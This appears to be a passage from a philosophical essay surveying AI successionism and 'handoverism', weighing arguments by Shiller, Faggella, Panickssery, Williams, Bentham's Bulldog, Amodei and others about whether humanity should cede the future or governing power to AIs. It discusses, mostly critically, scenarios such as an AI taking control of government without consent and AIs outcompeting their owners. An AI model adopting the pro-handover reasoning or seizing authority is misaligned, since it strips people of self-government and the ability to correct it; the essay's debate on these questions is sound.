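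Hanson's broad sense of descent also includes too much. A computer virus is a product of human civilisation, and so is the automated PepsiCo that Christiano imagined spreading through space. Neither has a claim to the future just because people made it. Hanson's argument is more convincing against someone who says that AIs don't count because they are outsiders than against someone who objects to what the AIs would do, where it has little force.

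### Acceptable, good or inevitable

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave the planet's resources to artificial creatures. He holds that people have a strong moral reason to give later generations a much better world if they can do so with a comparatively small sacrifice. He also finds it plausible that people will soon be able to give these creatures whatever traits they choose, including traits that make for better lives than human ones. His argument concerns who should exist later, so it doesn't require killing anyone, because people could stop having children.

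The last humans might suffer a significant loss. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine learning that humanity will soon die out because everyone has become infertile. He thinks many people would lose interest in much of what they now care about, such as curing a disease or improving a school, even though nobody's own life would be shorter. AI successors might restore some of that interest if they carried on the work. Even so, Shiller can point out that one or two generations would suffer this loss and countless later ones would benefit. Someone who rejects his conclusion mostly has to reject this way of weighing losses against benefits, and say that people have no duty to let humanity die out for the sake of beings who don't exist yet.

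Other writers find replacement acceptable only as a last resort. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça propose creating artificial successors in case runaway climate change or a pandemic wipes out humanity. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their proposal, objects that the same effort might be better used to prevent extinction, and that a rogue AI might want the successors' computers for itself. It also doubts that unconscious successors would be worth having. It argues that few people would choose extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, even to write a great novel, if nobody would ever consciously read it.

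Richard Sutton argues in four steps that succession is inevitable: no single authority decides what humanity will do, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton also thinks people should welcome succession, but that doesn't follow from its being inevitable. Death is inevitable too, and most people still try to put it off. The fourth step of his argument is the weakest, because power also depends on who owns the machines and what the laws allow, and the most intelligent people seldom run countries.

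A person can accept the prediction and regret it. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the science writer Ruxandra Teslo quotes someone at a large AI laboratory who expects a superintelligent AI to rule over people permanently. The speaker didn't prefer this outcome, but saw no other option and feared extinction more. Someone with that view isn't a successionist, because expecting AI rule is different from approving of it.

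Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to aim for a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that they would want it to take their place. He stresses that it should be conscious and keep developing new powers. David Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, summarises Faggella's view as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro once held such a view and now rejects it, though he still sees no scientific reason why humans must always be superior to machines.

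Superior ability alone, however, wouldn't entitle an AI to replace humanity, just as being better at chess doesn't entitle someone to a weaker player's property. Faggella's argument requires a successor that is better in some morally important way. But a morally better AI would presumably care what happened to people. *Should The Future Be Human?* makes this point about conquerors in general, arguing that they can't be as superior as they think if they are willing to kill for what they want. It is most favorable to an AI successor that doesn't want to replace humanity by force.

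### Taking your own side

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, accepts in her essay *Why I am not a successionist* (2025) that a definition of moral value that counts only biological humans would be hard to justify. She opposes successionism because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her family to strangers with similar qualities. She wouldn't sterilise her relatives so that kinder, happier people could take their place. She argues that each person may prefer their own family, without claiming that everyone ought to prefer hers, and she thinks most people share an interest in keeping that right.

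She would accept very gradual change if each generation approved of the next. To explain the difference, she imagines apes that raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the apes and take over the planet. The apes would have left the world to better creatures, but their line would have ended, whereas the apes that evolved into humans have descendants.

Critics reply that we have no reason to act on a preference just because evolution gave it to us, since people rightly resist other inborn preferences, such as a wish to hurt those who oppose them. Panickssery's defenders answer that wanting to hurt people conflicts with most of what we value, while wanting grandchildren usually doesn't. The wish for grandchildren avoids this conflict as long as there is room for everyone. If there were room for either a billion more humans or a billion conscious AIs, but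 not both, favouring humans would leave no room for the AIs.

Loving a family also differs from favouring a species. Ana loves her sister because they grew up together and have had thousands of conversations, and she has no such history with most of the eight billion other humans. Some people have claimed that their race was their family, and they were wrong to treat outsiders worse because of it.

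Bernard Williams tries to explain the difference in his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He agrees that humans have no special importance to the universe, but says nothing else does either, because the universe has no point of view. People have to decide what to do from a human point of view, and even their concern for animals is a human concern. He thinks the comparison with racism fails because racists seldom gave skin colour itself as their reason and instead invented claims about their victims' intelligence or character. But people openly give "It's a human being" as a reason, for example when a firefighter rescues a child before a dog.

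This describes how racists usually argued, but it doesn't explain what would be wrong with a racist who openly gave skin colour as the reason. A better answer might be that such a racist can't justify the policy to the people it harms. If so, AIs are a harder case than dogs, because an AI that really had interests could ask why they should count for less.

Williams imagines fair and benevolent aliens who come to Earth, study human history and conclude that things here will never improve until they remove us. He denies that we would have to agree with them, even if they had reasoned well. He thinks the relevant question at that point would be whose side you were on.

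*Should The Future Be Human?* uses a more violent case, in which an alien fleet comes to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. It expects that even Page would side with the humans. Nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. But this case is little help in judging whether humans may prefer their own values, because humans have an ordinary right to defend themselves. The aliens would have the same right if a human fleet attacked them. A better test would involve no force. Suppose friendly aliens ask people to leave them half of the empty galaxies, and would use them slightly better than people would. Anyone who refuses is relying on loyalty to humans or on doubts about the aliens, and many people might well agree to share.

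### Descent, likeness and consent

Two imaginary heirs help to show that these arguments rely on different things. Mira is a descendant of Ana's, born a thousand years from now. Her body is entirely human, but she doesn't care about friendship, truth or anyone's pain, and wants only to arrange stones in long rows. The second heir is an AI that cares about friends, honesty and the sick just as Ana does, and would make roughly the same choices.

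Most people would probably choose the AI over Mira to control the future, so similar values seem to matter more than descent for that decision. But if both were conscious and Ana could save only one of them from a fire, she might well save Mira, and few people would blame her. Family feeling can be a good reason to protect someone but a bad reason to put them in charge, which fits Christiano's distinction between deserving kindness and deserving power.

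| Argument | What it mainly relies on | Mira | The AI with Ana's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec and Hanson: AIs are our descendants | Descent in a broad sense | An heir | An heir |
| The reply to Hanson: future humans share our background | Likeness, with a shared background as evidence of it | A bad heir, despite the background | A good heir |
| Shiller: replace us with creatures that have better lives | How good the lives are | Depends on how good a life she has | Depends on how good a life it has |
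| Panickssery: people may prefer their own kind | Descent, and each generation's approval | An heir if each generation approved of the change | Not one of our kind |
| Williams: people may take the human side | Membership of a group | One of us | An outsider, perhaps a friendly one |
| The objection to replacement by force | Consent | May not take over by force | May not take over by force |

The reply to Hanson favors humans only because a shared background makes it more likely that later people will have similar values. That background is only evidence, so if somebody could verify that an AI had those values, its different background would no longer be a reason to reject it. Panickssery and Williams would still have a reason to reject it, since neither bases their preference for humans on what the outsiders value.

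The last row of the table raises a separate issue, which is consent. Suppose the AI with Ana's values takes control of the government without asking anyone, then passes exactly the laws that people would have voted for. The laws would be good, but many people would still feel wronged. If they are right, consent matters even when an AI's values are like their own. Consent isn't always enough, though. If a majority voted to put Mira in charge for ever, those voters could not complain, but their children and the minority would not have agreed to it.

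### Replacing people or transforming them

Successionism reached a wider public in 2026. Sigal Samuel reported for Vox, in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, on an invitation-only symposium in New York about Faggella's idea. When the former congressman Brad Carson said there that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Samuel writes that successionists believe AIs could become our moral superiors. They conclude that it is wrong to hold them down or even to align them with human values, and that people should hand over the world to them even if humanity goes extinct. In a Vox podcast, she discusses what this vision borrows from religious ideas of salvation and transcendence. The comparison may help explain the vision's appeal, but it doesn't show that the vision is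 false.

The philosopher Émile P. Torres argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), which discusses articles by Samuel and the statistician Olle Häggström, that the term "AI successionism" misleads readers because it covers only the plan to build entirely new digital beings that would displace humanity. Many people in Silicon Valley reject that plan but want to become posthuman themselves, by enhancing their bodies or uploading their minds. Torres regards these as two versions of the same "pro-extinctionist" outlook, one replacing us with something else and the other replacing our biological species with a transformed version of ourselves.

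That distinction corresponds to the one between descent and likeness. An upload of Ana would remember her sister and might still love her, so someone who cares about continuity could welcome the upload and still reject a machine built from scratch. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* calls such a future a "benign" extinction, in which the species disappears but the individuals live on in another form. It is an open question whether an upload would be Ana, or would feel anything.

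Torres's broader accusation, that people who hope to become posthuman also want ordinary humans to die out, is less well supported. Torres distinguishes a coexistence view, on which posthumans and ordinary humans would live side by side, from a replacement view, and argues that coexistence is implausible because posthumans would have no reason to keep useless people who use up resources. But that depends on what posthumans value. People spend money on elderly relatives and nature reserves without expecting a profit. Ordinary humans would be in danger if posthumans were indifferent to them or if generous posthumans lost out to competitors, but it doesn't follow that everyone who hopes to become posthuman wants this to happen. Torres concedes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would probably never say publicly that he wants ordinary humans to die out, and infers it from the likely outcome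 of what Amodei describes.

A post by Musk shows how hard it can be to tell these positions apart. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes him as writing in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing more to do. Many readers thought Musk was now ready to see machines replace humans, and Teslo thinks he has made peace with the possibility. But Musk didn't say people should disappear, and parents can consider their children's success their greatest achievement without wishing to die.

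### Handing over to AIs that reflect

A more moderate proposal would keep humans alive but put AIs in charge of the most important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog defends it in the guest essay that the research organisation Forethought published in June 2026. He would require evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, and they would have to be good at moral philosophy, which professional philosophers could help to judge. They would also need more stable preferences than current models have. He suspects, though, that if Claude were coherent enough to be president, he would usually prefer its decisions to those of most presidents.

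He responds to the worry about alien values by arguing that human values will either stay much the same over very long periods or change. Keeping them the same would require someone to lock them in, which he compares to the ancient Egyptians forcing every later society to share their beliefs. If values change without guidance, the ones that survive will be those that spread best. So he would rather let them change through the careful reasoning of AIs. He adds that every past society made terrible moral mistakes, and that it would be suspicious if ours were the first that didn't.

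The dilemma is a good reply to anyone who objects to AI only because values would change, but someone can still care about who changes them. People abolished slavery by arguing, campaigning, fighting and eventually passing laws. If an AI had imposed abolition on its own, slaves would have gained their freedom sooner, which would have mattered more than anything the slave owners lost. But this case is easy partly because we already know that slavery was wrong. When people can't tell whether an AI has found a moral truth or made a mistake, their power to refuse may be their only protection.

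Bentham's Bulldog also considers the objection that his plan would disenfranchise people. He replies that voters already hand decisions to elected representatives, and that we don't let children vote. He adds that future digital minds may vastly outnumber humans, so denying them political rights would disenfranchise far more beings than giving them those rights would. Letting digital minds vote would be one way to hand over power.

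The comparison with representatives is incomplete because voters can remove a bad government at the next election but may have no way to remove a superintelligent one. A problem with the argument from numbers is that digital minds are easy to copy. Suppose a town has 10,000 human voters and a company runs a million copies of one AI. If every copy gets a vote, that AI has about 99% of the votes, and whoever decided how many copies to make has in effect decided the election. One could instead give a vote to each kind of AI, but then the argument no longer depends on the number of minds. Also, a society that chose to create few digital minds would not be disenfranchising the ones it never created.

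Critics of such proposals call them handoverism, and Teslo's main objection is about consent. She can't see what democracy would mean in a world where people live comfortably but have no say in its direction, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also asks how anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent. She discusses an essay by Scott Alexander, who wrote *Should The Future Be Human?*, that describes several versions of a handover. She thinks he favours the one he calls "God", in which people who were satisfied that an AI was fully aligned would let it arrange the world as it saw fit.

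AI companies took up the argument in November 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises a report by the news site Axios, based on unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees believe humans will and should hand over authority to AI safely rather than fight to keep it. Executives at Meta and OpenAI publicly opposed handing control to AI, and Anthropic disputed the report. Amodei then wrote that people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026).

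Amodei's argument applies even to AIs with good values. Defenders of autocracy have long claimed that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this but thinks people should reject autocracy even if it is true, and he applies the same reasoning to government by AI. By this reasoning, an AI with exactly Ana's values would have no more right to rule her than one with Mira's.

### Between preservation and replacement

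Amodei would keep human self-government but let AIs do many tasks, such as driving cars, designing cancer drugs or writing software. He also thinks it may make sense to limit how far AI systems build their successors without supervision. Most people would probably choose this arrangement if they could have it. But governing itself consists largely of tasks. If AIs draft the laws, calculate the budget and advise every minister, officials may still sign each document without understanding any of them well enough to refuse. Levine's argument about competition suggests how this could happen without anyone choosing it.

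Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that the position is stable. In *Being Against Handoverism*, he argues that every alternative to a handover he has seen is either worse or would fall apart, except for not building superintelligent AI. He isn't defending the handover, and he would like somebody to find a better plan. His claim is about what is possible, so it doesn't answer Amodei's claim about what is legitimate. If both are right, people shouldn't build such systems until they know how to stay in charge of them.

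Another approach is to keep power spread out. In *AI: 'Handoverism'*, Parekh (2026) would rather have billions of AIs working for eight billion people than one or two AIs running everything. Ana's booking agent would then answer to Ana. That would avoid a single ruler, but the agents could still outcompete their owners, and people with more money could afford more of them.

People might also merge with AI. According to Torres, Sam Altman of OpenAI argues that this is the only way for people to survive superintelligence. *Should The Future Be Human?* is sceptical because people have never merged with their tools, even those that surgeons could have implanted. It also cites chess, where teams of grandmasters and programs could beat programs alone for about ten years, until the human no longer added anything. The human part of a merged mind might likewise become a handicap that its owner was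 under pressure to remove.

It is easier to imagine humans and AIs dividing the universe than sharing a government. If humans kept the solar system and AIs used the distant galaxies, as Bentham's Bulldog suggests, most people might give up little they care about. But some values apply everywhere. Someone who thinks factory farming is cruel won't accept it in a distant galaxy in exchange for a nearby one without it. Humans would also need a way to enforce the agreement, since AIs that controlled nearly everything else could take the solar system whenever they wanted.

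The last possibility is to preserve a way of revising values instead of the values themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should aim for what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people should care now about what they would care about after ideal reflection. He compares this to being about to drink something without knowing that it is poisoned. You have a reason to refuse the drink now, because you would refuse it if you knew.

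The poison example works because the drinker's aim stays the same and only a belief changes. Moral reflection can change the aim too. Someone might reason their way to a theory that recommends a vast population of barely happy people, and still prefer a less tidy morality that avoids this result. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if rationality doesn't require a tidy theory, AIs that are good at philosophy won't insist on one. This assumes the AIs would pursue only what reason requires, but their training might also have given them a preference for tidy theories.

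A method of reflection isn't neutral either. Somebody has to decide which arguments the AIs may use, whose values they start from and when they should stop. One safeguard is to require human approval at every step, as Panickssery does when she asks each generation to accept the next. People could then reject changes they didn't understand or couldn't bear. But approving each step doesn't mean approving of the eventual result. Ana might accept 40 small changes one at a time, even if their combined result would have horrified her at the start.
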